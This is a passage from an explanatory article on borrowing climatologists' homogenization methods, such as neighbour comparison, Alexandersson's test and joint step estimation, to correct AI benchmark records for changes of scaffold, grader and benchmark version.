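# Homogenizing AI evaluation records across changes of scaffold, grader and benchmark version

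## Why does a change of instrument distort a long record?

Homogenization means finding the changes in a long record that come from how people took the measurements, and adjusting the record to remove them. Climatologists developed it for temperature and rainfall series, where a new thermometer, a moved station or a different hour of reading can look just like a change in the climate. Histories of AI test scores have the same problem, because evaluators replace the software around a model, give it a larger budget, switch the grading method or revise the questions, and the scores from before and after the change end up on one curve. Nobody appears to have published an application of the climate algorithms to AI evaluation histories, so the case for borrowing them rests partly on measured breaks in AI records and partly on reasoning from the climate experience.

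### A thermometer and a coding test

Until the mid-1980s, observers in the US National Weather Service's Cooperative Network read liquid-in-glass thermometers inside a wooden box, the Cotton Region Shelter. The service then began installing an electronic sensor in a smaller radiation shield, the Maximum-Minimum Temperature System (MMTS). Doesken (2005), in *The National Weather Service MMTS (Maximum-Minimum Temperature System)*, calls this the largest single change in how the network measured temperature since its founding in the 1800s. At Fort Collins, Colorado, his group ran both instruments four metres apart for twenty years. The new sensor read cooler during daylight in every season, but at night the two readings were nearly the same. The daytime difference was largest when the sun was low, the sky was clear, the wind was light and there was fresh snow on the ground.

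*Effects of MMTS on Long-Term Extreme Temperature Trends* (Kunkel, Doesken and colleagues, 2017) combines the Fort Collins data with a second long comparison at Rutgers University in New Jersey. The old thermometer gave daily maxima about 0.4°C warmer than the new one, and 0.5 to 0.8°C warmer on the days with the lowest maxima. For extreme minima the gap was around 0.1°C or less. So when a station switches instruments and continues the same record, its daily maxima appear to fall by about 0.4°C even though the air has not cooled.

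The AI case concerns a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the fault, changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. The model needs a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, made a major upgrade to its scaffold on 12 February 2026. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it reran key models under the new set-up and their performance improved "significantly", although the models themselves had not changed. The changelog gives no figure for the gain, which cannot be credited to the scaffold alone because Epoch AI changed the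 computing environments and the token limits (the amount of text a model may read and write) in the same upgrade. The default graph now shows only results from the new version onwards.

SWE-bench has a similar problem. Its maintainers run every model inside one deliberately plain scaffold to compare models on equal terms, but they warn that results from releases 1.x and 2.x of that scaffold are "not necessarily comparable", even on the same 500 problems. In 1.x the software extracted the model's commands from its written output, whereas in 2.x the model issues them through a formal tool-calling interface. The maintainers also stopped fixing the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words.

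### Offset, noise and true level

A simple model covers both stories:

observed score = true level + measurement offset + noise

The true level is what we want to measure, such as the air temperature or what the models of a given date can do. The offset is what the measuring set-up consistently adds or subtracts. Noise varies by chance from one measurement to the next. More data reduces the noise but not the offset. Epoch AI uses 484 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points from the choice of tasks alone. Four times as many tasks would halve that error.

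It isn't always obvious whether a difference in scores is an offset from a change of instrument or random variation between runs. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports a trial of different prompts and temperature settings for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with 198 multiple-choice questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same implementation varied over a similar range.

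The model works better for AI scores when they are converted from percentages to logits. Percentages have a floor and a ceiling, so five points near the top mean more than five points in the middle. The logit, the usual remedy, is the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at 50% and has no limit in either direction. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a related coding benchmark, under a standardised scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, its developer's own product. That 9.5-point gap is 0.38 logits, and the same shift in logits would raise a score of 90% only to about 93%.

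A break is a lasting shift in a record caused by a change in measurement. A real jump is a sudden change in the thing measured, such as when a new model generation is much more capable than the last. Measurement error that builds up slowly is gradual drift. *Homogeneity Adjustments of In Situ Atmospheric Climate Data* (Peterson, Easterling and colleagues, 1998) uses the classic definition of a homogeneous climate series, one whose variations come only from variations in weather and climate. By this standard, scores in a homogeneous AI record would change only because the models changed.

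Fort Collins also shows drift. The station kept its old glass thermometers as the primary instrument throughout, so its official record has no MMTS break. The record still shows a marked upward trend, which Ryan and Doesken (2014), in *Temperature Continuity Study at the Historic Fort Collins, CO Weather Station*, attribute to the growth of the town around the station. A bus terminal built just south of the instruments in 2002 added a detectable 0.3°F to summer maxima compared with nearby stations.

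The AI counterpart is contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives evidence that models which had seen the problems in training were more likely to solve them, and concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect this exposure. If exposure rises with each generation of models, the resulting distortion can't be traced to a single date and won't appear in any changelog.

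A single record gives little help in distinguishing real changes from instrumental ones. As Peterson and colleagues point out, a change in one station's data may be a real change in climate, and a real change may also hide an instrumental one. Climatologists mostly deal with this by comparing neighbouring stations, which have the same weather but usually aren't repaired at the same time. The comparison fails when a measurement change affects all the records at about the same time, which is called a shared break. For example, Finland's whole station network switched to a new type of precipitation gauge in 1909 and again in 1981.

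### What a score depends on

The single offset in the simple model stands for a good many separate choices. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes them out. Leaving off the subscripts, his equation is:

score = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here θ is the underlying ability of one model at one date. The function h turns ability into a score and is specific to one version of one benchmark, where a version is an exact edition of the tasks and rules. The protocol p consists of the prompts and scaffold, and r is the resources the model may use while working. The judge j, or grader, is the test code, person or AI model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. The last term, ε, is noise. Each score has seven labels: model, benchmark, version, protocol, resources, judge and date. Of these, a typical progress chart shows the model, benchmark and date.

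Costa calls the equation an accounting identity and does not fit it to data. The equation is useful for exposing assumptions. For example, anyone who draws a trend line through the scores of successive models and reads it as a trend in θ assumes that the other labels stayed fixed or that someone has adjusted for their changes.

The identity is also more general than "true level plus offset", because it doesn't require a new scaffold to help every model equally. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter especially for weaker models. Where that holds, changing the scaffold compresses the scale as well as shifting it, so subtracting one constant from all the later scores won't restore the old record. Costa's own comparison of two versions of a benchmark suggests a similar change of scale. It still makes sense to start with a constant offset, because its effect on a trend can be calculated exactly.

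A harder problem is that a language model's ability to repair software has no "true level" until someone has chosen its tools and budget, whereas air temperature exists whether or not anyone reads a thermometer. Evaluators call everything they do to get a model's best performance "elicitation", including prompting, tools, scaffold, number of attempts and token budget. Better elicitation may uncover ability that the model already had, so it's fair to ask why anyone would want to correct for it.

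Whether a change of scaffold distorts a record depends on what the record is for. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* complains that people read one composite number in three incompatible ways: as a property of the model, as a measure of the field's progress, and as a property of the whole agent. Epoch AI recommends a standardised scaffold for comparing models and the leading commercial products for finding out what the frontier can do. If the record is meant to show how fast models improve, a new scaffold partway through is a break. But if it is meant to show what an attacker with the best available tools could manage this year, the scaffold is part of the threat, and removing its effect would remove part of what is being measured. Even then, the record is sound only if each year's models were tested with the best tools of that year. Testing 2024 models with a poor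 scaffold and 2026 models with an excellent one answers neither question, unless the poor scaffold was the best available in 2024.

### What one break does to a straight line

Suppose the true level rises steadily and evaluators measure it at even intervals over T years. At a fraction f of the way through, the set-up changes and every later score goes up by δ. If someone unaware of the change fits an ordinary least-squares line to the whole record, the jump will make the estimated slope too steep.

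Least squares is additive, so the fitted slope equals the true slope plus the slope of a line fitted to the step alone. That second slope is the sum of (time minus mean time) × (step value), divided by the sum of (time minus mean time)². With many evenly spaced points the sums become integrals. The mean time is T/2, and the denominator comes to T³/12. In the numerator the step is zero before fT and δ afterwards, so only the later part counts, and it comes to δT²f(1−f)/2. Dividing one by the other gives

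added slope = 6f(1−f)δ/T

If a step of 0.8 logits occurs in the middle of a three-year record, f is 0.5 and the added slope is 6 × 0.25 × 0.8 / 3 = 0.4 logits a year. A true slope of 1.0 logit a year therefore appears as 1.4. With twelve quarterly measurements the exact added slope is 0.403, so the formula is accurate enough for short series. A step of 0.8 logits is large, about twice the Claude Opus 4.5 gap above, and would move a model from 50% to 69%.

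The position of the break and the length of the record both matter, and length matters more:

| Length of record | Break one tenth of the way in | Break a quarter of the way in | Break at the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 3 years | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10 years | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 30 years | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

*Slope added by an uncorrected step of 0.8 logits, in logits per year.*

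A step distorts the slope most when it falls in the middle of the record, where it adds 1.5δ/T. Over the full record, this adds one and a half times the size of the step to the fitted line's rise. The fit can still look good. In the worked example, which has no noise, the wrong line accounts for 97% of the variance in the scores, and the typical error is 0.2 logits. Ordinary differences between developers' models could easily hide an error of that size.

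The effects of several breaks add up, each with its own f and δ. If the breaks point in random directions, their effects tend to cancel. In AI records they may not, because evaluators who replace a scaffold usually want to get more out of the model, and each such upgrade would tilt the line upwards. Harder editions of a benchmark tilt it downwards. The net effect has to be measured for each record.

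The formula applies to any scale on which progress is roughly a straight line. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a time horizon for each model. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Analysts plot time horizons in doublings. If a revised set-up made every horizon in the second half of a three-year record 1.5 times as long, a true doubling time of six months would appear as about 5.2 months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, is estimated from results on many benchmarks, so breaks in those benchmarks can carry over into the index.

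### Short records and disputed capabilities

A drop of 0.4°C in the middle of a forty-year series of daily maxima takes 0.15°C per decade off the trend, which is serious for that one station. Yet when Kunkel and colleagues tested adjustments on a set of long-running stations, they judged the effects on temperature extremes too small to overturn broad conclusions about national trends. A finer claim, that daytime and night-time extremes behave differently, might need re-examination. The new sensor had lowered daytime readings and left night-time readings almost unchanged, so it had produced part of that difference.

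AI records are a few years long, and people often use them to support claims that depend on the precise rate of progress, such as that progress has sped up or that a capability will reach some level by a given date. Two forecasters might disagree about how soon models will be able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided, even if they accept the same test and the same danger threshold, 2.8 logits above today's models. If one estimates progress at 1.4 logits a year and the other at 1.0, the first will expect models to reach the threshold in two years and the second in 2.8. A single scaffold upgrade that neither mentioned could account for the whole difference, which is nearly ten months of preparation time.

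Independent records would help to settle this, but they are scarce. Costa audited a selected public record of 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found that 52 of its 71 substantive quantitative results (73%) came from one programme, METR's time-horizon measurements. He does not fault METR, whose documentation made his audit possible. But a change in that programme's set-up would affect most of the evidence in his sample, and there are few overlapping records to reveal it.

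Epoch AI's solution of rerunning key models and restarting the graph keeps the break out of the trend line. But models that nobody reruns drop out, and if those are the oldest ones, T in the same formula gets smaller and the next break distorts the slope more. Leaving the scores alone is no safer, and neither is assuming that every sudden rise is an artefact. If someone subtracts 0.8 logits from the later scores when the models really had improved by that much, a true slope of 1.4 becomes 1.0, and people relying on the record will think they have more time than they do.

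## How do climatologists find and remove breaks in station records?

Climatologists also risk removing a real change along with an artificial one. They limit this risk by comparing each station with its neighbours, and they have practised on many records. Venema, Mestre and colleagues (2012), in *Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data*, report that studies of long Western temperature series find roughly one break every 15 to 20 years, so a century of readings usually contains five to seven. The breaks are often about as large as the climate change over the whole twentieth century.

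*Bias correction in daily maximum and minimum temperature measurements* (2018) lists changes in land use around a station as a known cause of breaks, along with new thermometers, station moves and different reading times. Averaging over many stations often doesn't cancel the effects. Venema and colleagues note that the temperature trend in the Greater Alpine Region between the 1870s and the 1980s was off by half a degree because the network had become less urban and observing times had changed. Early rain gauges in the region stood higher above the ground and recorded about 10% too little.

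The best-known American record comes from the US Historical Climatology Network, 1,218 long-running stations selected from the Cooperative Network. Menne, Williams and Vose (2009), in *The U.S. Historical Climatology Network Monthly Temperature Data, Version 2*, found around 6,000 significant breaks in its daily maxima and 7,000 in its minima, over about 120,000 station-years. About half of these breaks are unexplained in the station histories. Minima probably have more breaks because the air near the ground is calm at dawn and takes on the temperature of the nearest surfaces, so even a short move can change the minimum. During the day the air mixes and evens out such differences.

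### Two changes in American weather stations

Most observers in the Cooperative Network are volunteers who check their thermometers once a day. They read the highest and lowest temperatures since the last visit, then reset the instruments. Suppose a Tuesday reaches 35°C at four in the afternoon, and it is still 34°C when the observer resets the thermometer at five. Wednesday peaks at only 27°C, but at five that day the thermometer shows a high of 34°C, the temperature just after Tuesday's reset, so the record counts the hot day twice. An observer who comes at seven in the morning avoids this problem but counts cold dawns twice.

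Before the 1940s most observers took their readings near sunset, as the Weather Bureau instructed. Over the following decades the network switched to morning readings, which suited hydrologists. The switch lowered recorded temperatures, although the climate had not cooled.

Skeptical Science's *Surface Temperature Measurements* explains that estimating the bias takes hourly data because its size depends on the local weather. With hourly temperatures, analysts can calculate what an observer would have recorded at any reading time. The American correction is an equation fitted to such calculations for 79 stations. Analysts apply it to stations that have only daily readings and a record of when the observer took them. In *An evaluation of the time of observation bias adjustment*, Vose, Williams and colleagues (2003) checked the equation against hourly data from 500 stations and the recorded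 reading times against an independent source, and the results supported both.

This correction does not use neighbouring stations. But each volunteer changed hours on a particular date, so the change also appears as a step in that station's record. Skeptical Science's *Understanding Time of Observation Bias* says the separate correction is therefore no longer strictly necessary.

The other big change was the electronic thermometer that Doesken's group tested at Fort Collins. In the first version of the network's data, analysts corrected for the average shift at stations that had changed instruments without moving, which was a drop of 0.4°C in maxima and a rise of 0.3°C in minima. For version 2, Menne and colleagues estimated the shift at each station separately. Only about 40% of roughly 850 conversions produced a statistically significant shift, and those shifts averaged −0.52°C for maxima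 and +0.37°C for minima. The old correction had been too large on average across all the converted stations, some of which had moved when they received the new instrument.

The other 60% may also have been affected, because a shift too small to detect can still bias a record. The rise in minima is odd, because the two instruments had agreed at night at Fort Collins. Perhaps many conversions changed more than the sensor.

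| | Raw readings | After the observing-time correction | After all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily maxima | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.064 |
| Daily minima | 0.054 | 0.076 | 0.075 |

*US temperature trends for 1895–2007 in °C per decade, from Menne and colleagues.*

Nearly three quarters of the final trend in maxima comes from the corrections, so the trend's accuracy depends heavily on how well the method distinguishes breaks from changes in climate.

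### Subtracting a neighbour

Domonkos (2025), in *Benova and Cenova Models in the Homogenization of Climatic Time Series*, also splits each reading into true level, offset and noise, but calls the first two the climate signal and the station effect. Two nearby stations have almost the same climate signal, so subtracting one record from the other leaves

difference = (station effect at X − station effect at Y) + noise

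In relative homogenization, climatologists subtract a neighboring station's record from the record they are checking to get a difference series. If neither station changes, this series fluctuates around a constant level. One station may always be colder because it is higher up a hill, but that only affects what the level is. When one of the stations gets a new thermometer, the level shifts. For rainfall, analysts usually divide instead of subtracting, because a badly placed gauge misses a percentage of the rain rather than a fixed amount.

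Subtraction also makes small breaks easier to see if the two stations' records are correlated strongly enough. If both records have variance σ² and their correlation is r, the difference has variance 2σ²(1−r). At a correlation of 0.5 this equals σ², so subtraction does not reduce the noise. At 0.8 it falls to 0.4σ². Menne and Williams (2009), in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*, compared American temperature stations with their 100 nearest neighbours and found correlations of at least 0.8 in 90% of cases.

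Breaks can also hide that two stations are good neighbours. Two stations 8 km apart at Hattula in southern Finland recorded cloud cover under mostly the same sky, yet the correlation between their annual averages was −0.16, probably because the observers had changed several times. When Tuomenvirta (2002), in *Homogeneity Testing and Adjustment of Climatic Time Series in Finland*, compared the year-to-year changes instead, the correlation rose to 0.84. A step affects every later value in a record but only one of the year-to-year changes, so analysts often choose neighbours by correlating those changes.

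### A test for one step

Some steps in a station record are obvious on a graph, but noise can also produce convincing ones. To tell them apart, climatologists usually use the standard normal homogeneity test, which Alexandersson developed in the 1980s and the Finnish weather service adopted. *MSR-CP* (2026), a study of rainfall in West Bengal, still includes it among the standard methods.

The analyst takes a difference series of n years, subtracts its mean from every value and divides by its standard deviation. The standardised values, z, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The next step is to split the series after year k and calculate

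T(k) = k·z̄₁² + (n−k)·z̄₂²

z̄₁ is the mean of the first k values and z̄₂ is the mean of the rest. Both should be close to zero if there is no break. A break moves them to opposite sides of zero, and squaring keeps the two departures from cancelling. The factors k and n−k weight each squared mean by the number of years it covers, because a thirty-year average varies less than a three-year one, so the same departure from zero is stronger evidence in the longer stretch. With purely random data, T(k) averages 1 whatever the value of k.

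Since the standardised values add up to zero, the formula can also be written as

T(k) = k(n−k)(z̄₂ − z̄₁)² / n

This version shows that the test compares the level before the split with the level after it. The analyst calculates T for every possible k and takes the highest value. If that value exceeds a threshold, its k is the most probable last year at the old level, and the difference between the two means, in the original units, estimates the size of the step.

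The thresholds come from computer simulations of series without breaks. They have to allow for the fact that the highest of many values of T will often be large by chance. Large chance values are most common near the ends of a series, where Tuomenvirta warns that a few unusual years can produce one. *MSR-CP* still recommends the test for breaks near the beginning or end, over an alternative that works better in the middle. This is consistent with the warning, because a test that is sensitive near the ends will also respond to chance variation there.

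Tuomenvirta, for example, compared annual precipitation at Turku airport in Finland for 1960–99 with that of neighbouring stations. The test statistic T reached 18.1 in 1979, well above the 95% threshold. The station history showed that the observing site had moved within the airport. The gauge caught about 8% more at its new position, so he multiplied the earlier values by 1.08. When he ran the test again, it found no significant break.

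### Three stations and ten years

A significant step in a difference series could come from a change at either station. A rise in A − B could mean that A started reading too high or that B started reading too low. Comparing both with a third station can show which one changed, as in the following invented temperatures.

| Year | A | B | C | A − B | C − B | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
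| 2 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 10.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 10.9 | 9.7 | 11.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 8 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 10.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 10.9 | 9.7 | 11.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
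| Mean, years 1–6 | 10.00 | 9.50 | 10.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Mean, years 7–10 | 10.70 | 9.40 | 11.05 | 1.30 | 1.65 | −0.35 |

*Invented annual mean temperatures at three stations, in °C.*

B's average hardly changes after year 6, although the other two stations warm by about 0.7°C. B's new thermometer reads too low and hides the warming, so someone who saw only B's record would conclude that the climate had been stable.

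For A − B, the ten differences have a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Splitting after year 6 gives z̄₁ = (0.50 − 0.82)/0.43 = −0.74 and z̄₂ = (1.30 − 0.82)/0.43 = 1.11. So T(6) is 6 × 0.55 + 4 × 1.24, or about 8.2. The neighbouring splits give 5.5 and 6.1, so the most probable break comes after year 6. T for C − B also peaks after year 6, at 8.4. The highest T for A − C is only 2.7, after year 1.

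The test can split the ten years in nine places, and each could produce a false alarm by chance. Dividing a total false-alarm risk of 5% equally among the nine gives a cautious threshold of about 5.7 for these values. The values for A − B and C − B exceed it, but the value for A − C doesn't.

Each significant break now adds one to the count of both stations in the pair. For year 6, B has a count of two, while A and C have one each. B has the highest count, so the break is attributed to B. That break also explains the counts for A and C, so once those are removed, no breaks are left unexplained.

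The comparison with A suggests that B dropped by 0.80°C, and the comparison with C suggests 0.85°C. We lower B's first six years by the average, 0.825°C, to bring them into line with the new thermometer. B now warms by 0.725°C, which is exactly the average of the warming at A and C because the size of the adjustment came from those two stations. The corrected record is useful for describing the region, but it provides no independent evidence of how much the region warmed between the two periods.

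The marks would fall in the same places if B had not changed and A and C had begun to read 0.8°C too high after year 6. Using more neighbours makes such a coincidence less likely, but doesn't help if the stations share a break.

### From three stations to thousands

In the 2009 paper, Menne and Williams automated this procedure for monthly data from a large network. Their pairwise algorithm first finds each station's 100 nearest neighbours, ranks them by how well their month-to-month changes correlate with the station's, and keeps about 40. Where possible, it ensures that at least seven neighbours have data in every month, replacing well-correlated stations with less similar ones if necessary.

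The algorithm then subtracts each neighbour's record from the target station's and runs Alexandersson's test on each difference series. An older and simpler method is to average the neighbours into one reference series and make a single comparison. Averaging reduces noise, but a break in one neighbour can pass into the reference, and the analyst may then attribute it to the target. Menne and Williams simulated this problem with a target that had no breaks and five neighbours that had two each. The pairwise algorithm correctly found no breaks in the target in 95% of cases, while the averaged reference never did. In some of their other simulations, though, the averaged reference found more of the real breaks.

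When the test finds a step, the algorithm checks whether something else would describe the data better. It fits five models to the stretch around the suspected break: a constant level, a steady trend, a step between two constant levels, a step within one trend, and a step where the trend also changes. More complicated models always fit at least as well, so the algorithm compares them by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises every extra parameter. For n monthly values and p parameters,

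BIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + p·ln(n)

where SSE is the sum of the squared errors, and the lowest value wins. In a stretch of 240 months, an extra parameter has to reduce the squared error by about 2.3% to justify itself. If a steady trend wins, the algorithm drops the supposed break.

The algorithm then works out which station each break belongs to by counting marks, as in the small example. It finds the station and date with the most marks, attributes the break to that station, removes the corresponding marks from its neighbours and starts again. It stops when no station has more than one mark for any date.

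Noise makes the dates less consistent than in the example. One real break may appear in March in one difference series and in July in another, particularly if it is small. The algorithm groups dates that could plausibly mark the same event, then uses the station histories for the first time. If a history records a move or a new instrument within the plausible period, the algorithm adopts that date. Otherwise it takes the most common date in the group.

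The algorithm estimates the size of the break once from each neighbour that has no breaks of its own for at least 24 months on either side. It needs at least three estimates, so it would have found the break at station B but left it uncorrected. The algorithm takes the median, which a single bad neighbour can't easily distort, and adjusts the record only if the estimates agree well enough to rule out a break of zero.

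The last step is to shift the earlier part of the record to match the current set-up, so that new readings can be added without correction. Tuomenvirta follows the same convention and insists that the original data be kept, because someone may later find a better method.

At Chula Vista in California, the algorithm found two significant breaks in the daily maxima. Both matched documented moves of the station, in January 1982 and April 1985.

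A constant adjustment isn't always enough. In 1983 the station at Oulu in northern Finland moved from the town centre, beside the sea, to a university campus about 5 km inland. The old site was 0.73°C warmer in December on average, but the difference was larger in the coldest months because the sea kept the old site mild. Tuomenvirta therefore lowered the old December temperatures by 0.73°C, plus a further 0.08°C for every degree the month was colder than normal. A December 10°C below normal needed a correction of about −1.5°C. The method needs good neighbouring records because it has to estimate how the correction changes with temperature as well as its average size.

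### Sudden steps and gradual drift

Some station effects change slowly. The weather station at Lapinjärvi in southern Finland stayed at the same farmhouse from 1955 to 1996. Photographs from 1955 show a yard open to the fields. By 1978, a spruce hedge about three metres high surrounded it, and the garden had apple trees and tall bushes. Tuomenvirta used a version of Alexandersson's test designed for gradual changes and got 12.9 for precipitation and 16.6 for temperature, both above the threshold of 7.1. Few stations have such good photographs, and he notes that environmental changes are often hard to spot in inspection reports.

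Removing sudden steps but leaving gradual changes alone, since some of them could be real, can create false trends. When Menne and Williams tried this, 15 to 20% of the adjusted series ended up with physically unrealistic trends. The most extreme case was the series of minimum temperatures at Cheesman, Colorado. Its readings repeatedly drifted away from those at neighbouring stations and then jumped back, sometimes by more than 4°C in five years. A tree that grows beside a thermometer until somebody cuts it down could produce such a pattern. Removing only the jumps joins the drifts end to end, so four drifts of 1°C, each followed by a jump back, would become a false trend of 4°C.

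Ideally, analysts would correct a drift with a gradual adjustment and a step with an abrupt one. But while a step appears on the same date in every comparison with a neighbour, a drift may seem to start and end at different times, depending on how each neighbour's own record was changing. As a compromise, Menne and Williams's algorithm considers trends when deciding whether a break exists, but estimates every adjustment as the difference between the averages before and after the break. The estimated step includes part of the drift, so removing the step brings the station closer to its neighbours.

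The compromise suits studies of regional climate. It is less suitable for studying how a growing town affects one station, because it removes much of that effect. Drift that many neighbouring stations share stays in the record.

Some apparent drift may actually be a series of undetected steps. In the American data, a model with some kind of trend fitted best around about half of the detected steps. Menne and Williams found that such models also sometimes fitted best in simulated records that contained only steps, though less often than in the real data. The algorithm had missed some of the smaller steps, and several missed steps in the same direction look like a trend.

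### What a station history adds

If an observer's log shows that a station changed thermometers in June 1986, the analyst has only one date to test, so the threshold for detecting a break is lower. The reduction is large in a short record. For ten annual values, the threshold for T is 3.6 at a single known date and about 5.7 when the date is unknown. A documented step therefore has to account for at least 40% of the variance in the difference series, and an undocumented one for about 64%. Many real breaks fall between these limits, and analysts can confirm them only if somebody wrote down the date.

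The pairwise algorithm takes advantage of this by first searching without the histories and then adding documented events that the search may have missed. Beaulieu (2010), in *A Bayesian Normal Homogeneity Test*, argues that an ideal method would use the histories and the neighbours at the same time.

A station's history usually gives the date of a change but not its effect, unless someone ran the old and new set-ups side by side, as at Fort Collins. Such comparisons are rare, and Finnish climatologists could use them for only a few of the documented station moves. They corrected for known nationwide changes before comparing stations.

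Correcting only the documented changes can make a record worse, because they may not be a random sample of all the changes that took place. In the first version of the American network's data, analysts corrected only the breaks that appeared in the station histories. For daily minimum temperatures, more of these breaks were downward steps than upward ones, so removing them added warming. The undocumented breaks, which the analysts hadn't looked for, were mostly upward. A separate correction for the growth of towns happened to offset much of the error, but the first version still gave a trend in minimum temperatures of 0.090°C per decade, compared with 0.075°C in version 2, which corrects both kinds of break.

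### Several breaks in one record

Alexandersson's test assumes at most one break, but most long records have several. The simple solution is to find the largest break, split the record there, and test each part again. This can fail when two breaks cancel each other. Suppose a station reads correctly for forty years, then 0.8°C too high for ten years, then correctly for another fifty. Wherever the record is split, the averages before and after the split differ by at most 0.16°C, so the test may miss both breaks.

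*Detection of Undocumented Changepoints Using Multiple Test Statistics and Composite Reference Series* (Menne and Williams, 2005) compared repeated splitting with a joint search for the best set of breaks. A series of n values has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sets of breaks, which is 512 for ten annual values and about 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred. Dynamic programming finds the best set without trying them all. But adding a break always improves the fit, so the analyst has to choose a penalty for each one. A low penalty produces many false breaks, a high one misses real breaks, and the right setting may not be obvious. Menne and Williams kept repeated splitting but checked after each round whether the earlier breaks were still needed. This method compared well with the joint search, although they expected the joint search to do better when breaks are close together.

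The same choice arises when analysts estimate the size of breaks. Suppose station A in the small example also had a fault and read 0.6°C too low in years 9 and 10. Comparing B with the whole of A would then give a step of 0.50°C at B instead of 0.80°C. An analyst who corrects one break at a time can avoid this by ignoring the last two years at A, but that wastes data, and in a network with many breaks there may be little left to compare.

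The alternative is to estimate all the steps together. Domonkos calls this method Benova; it used to be called ANOVA. Each station's record is divided at its breaks, and the station effect is assumed to be constant within each part. This gives two sets of equations:

- For each part of each record, the average observed value equals the average climate signal over those years plus the station effect.
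- For each year, the average observed value across the stations equals the climate signal plus the average of the station effects in force that year.

In the original example, the unknowns are ten yearly climate values and four station effects, because B has one effect before the break and another after it. Adding a degree to every climate value and subtracting it from every station effect would still satisfy the equations, so they can determine only differences, which are enough to correct a break. With one break in the network, the equations again give 0.825°C for B. With a second break at A, they use all ten years and estimate both steps at once.

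Domonkos argues that the combined effect of the breaks matters more than the size of any one of them, because the combined effect determines the long-term trend. He considers the joint method optimal in theory and in tests, and uses it in his homogenization software, ACMANT. The method's accuracy depends mostly on whether the earlier search found the right breaks. Its equations take the list of break dates as given, so the effect of any missing break ends up in the estimates of the climate and of the sizes of the other breaks.

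## How accurate are the climate corrections, and when do they fail?

A corrected record can agree closely with its neighbours and still be wrong. Climatologists can't check this directly at real stations, because nobody knows what a perfect thermometer would have read there in 1910. They therefore test their methods on artificial networks. One person simulates a century of temperatures, keeps the original and adds breaks to a copy. Participants correct the copy without seeing the original or knowing where the breaks are, then return it to be scored against the original.

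### Fifteen artificial networks

Venema and colleagues organised the first blind test of this kind that was open to anyone. Venema generated the data alone, since many of the other participants had developed the algorithms being tested. The networks had 5, 9 or 15 stations, whose records resembled each other as closely as real station records do in Austria, France and Catalonia. Each network had its own random long-term trend, so participants couldn't improve their scores by assuming the usual amount of global warming.

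Venema then added about five breaks per station per century, typically of around 0.8°C. In 30% of the networks, he also made 30% of the stations shift at the same time by similar amounts. One station in ten drifted for 30 to 60 years, and half of these then jumped back to normal. Finally, he deleted some of the data, including many readings from the Second World War.

Participants returned 25 sets of corrections before the deadline, some of them incomplete. The main results come from 15 temperature networks with 111 stations. Venema had made 20 networks, but five were left out because some of the real records he imitated still contained breaks, which were copied into the supposedly true data.

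| Method | Trend error, single stations | Trend error, network averages | Breaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.19 | 0.53 | – |
| PRODIGE (monthly version) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 39% |
| American pairwise algorithm | 0.69 | 0.48 | 34% |
| AnClim | 0.77 | 0.70 | 18% |
| Each station on its own | 2.52 | 1.15 | 21% |

*Typical (root-mean-square) error in temperature trends, in °C per century, and share of planted breaks found, from Venema and colleagues.*

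PRODIGE estimates all the steps jointly, as Domonkos recommends, and it removed almost three quarters of the error in station trends. The method in the last row did not use neighbouring stations and more than doubled the error. The American algorithm raised almost no false alarms and made hardly any station worse, but it barely improved the network averages. Two versions that its developers adapted to small networks did slightly better.

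Methods that found more breaks didn't always produce more accurate trends. Domonkos's ACMANT found half of the breaks, but its errors in station trends were about twice as large as PRODIGE's. After the deadline, he fixed a flaw in how the program used neighbouring stations and adopted PRODIGE's joint estimation, and the error fell from 0.63 to 0.23°C per century. By then he had seen the answers and tuned the program on the same data, so the improvement may be smaller on real records. The same doubt applies to an AI model's benchmark score when the model has trained on the benchmark's questions.

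The results also depended on who ran the software. PRODIGE's own team halved the error in network trends, but two first-time users running it on six of the networks achieved no improvement. Rainfall was harder to correct, and only three of 11 sets of corrections improved the trends in network-average rainfall. Most of the others made them worse.

### A hundred versions of one algorithm

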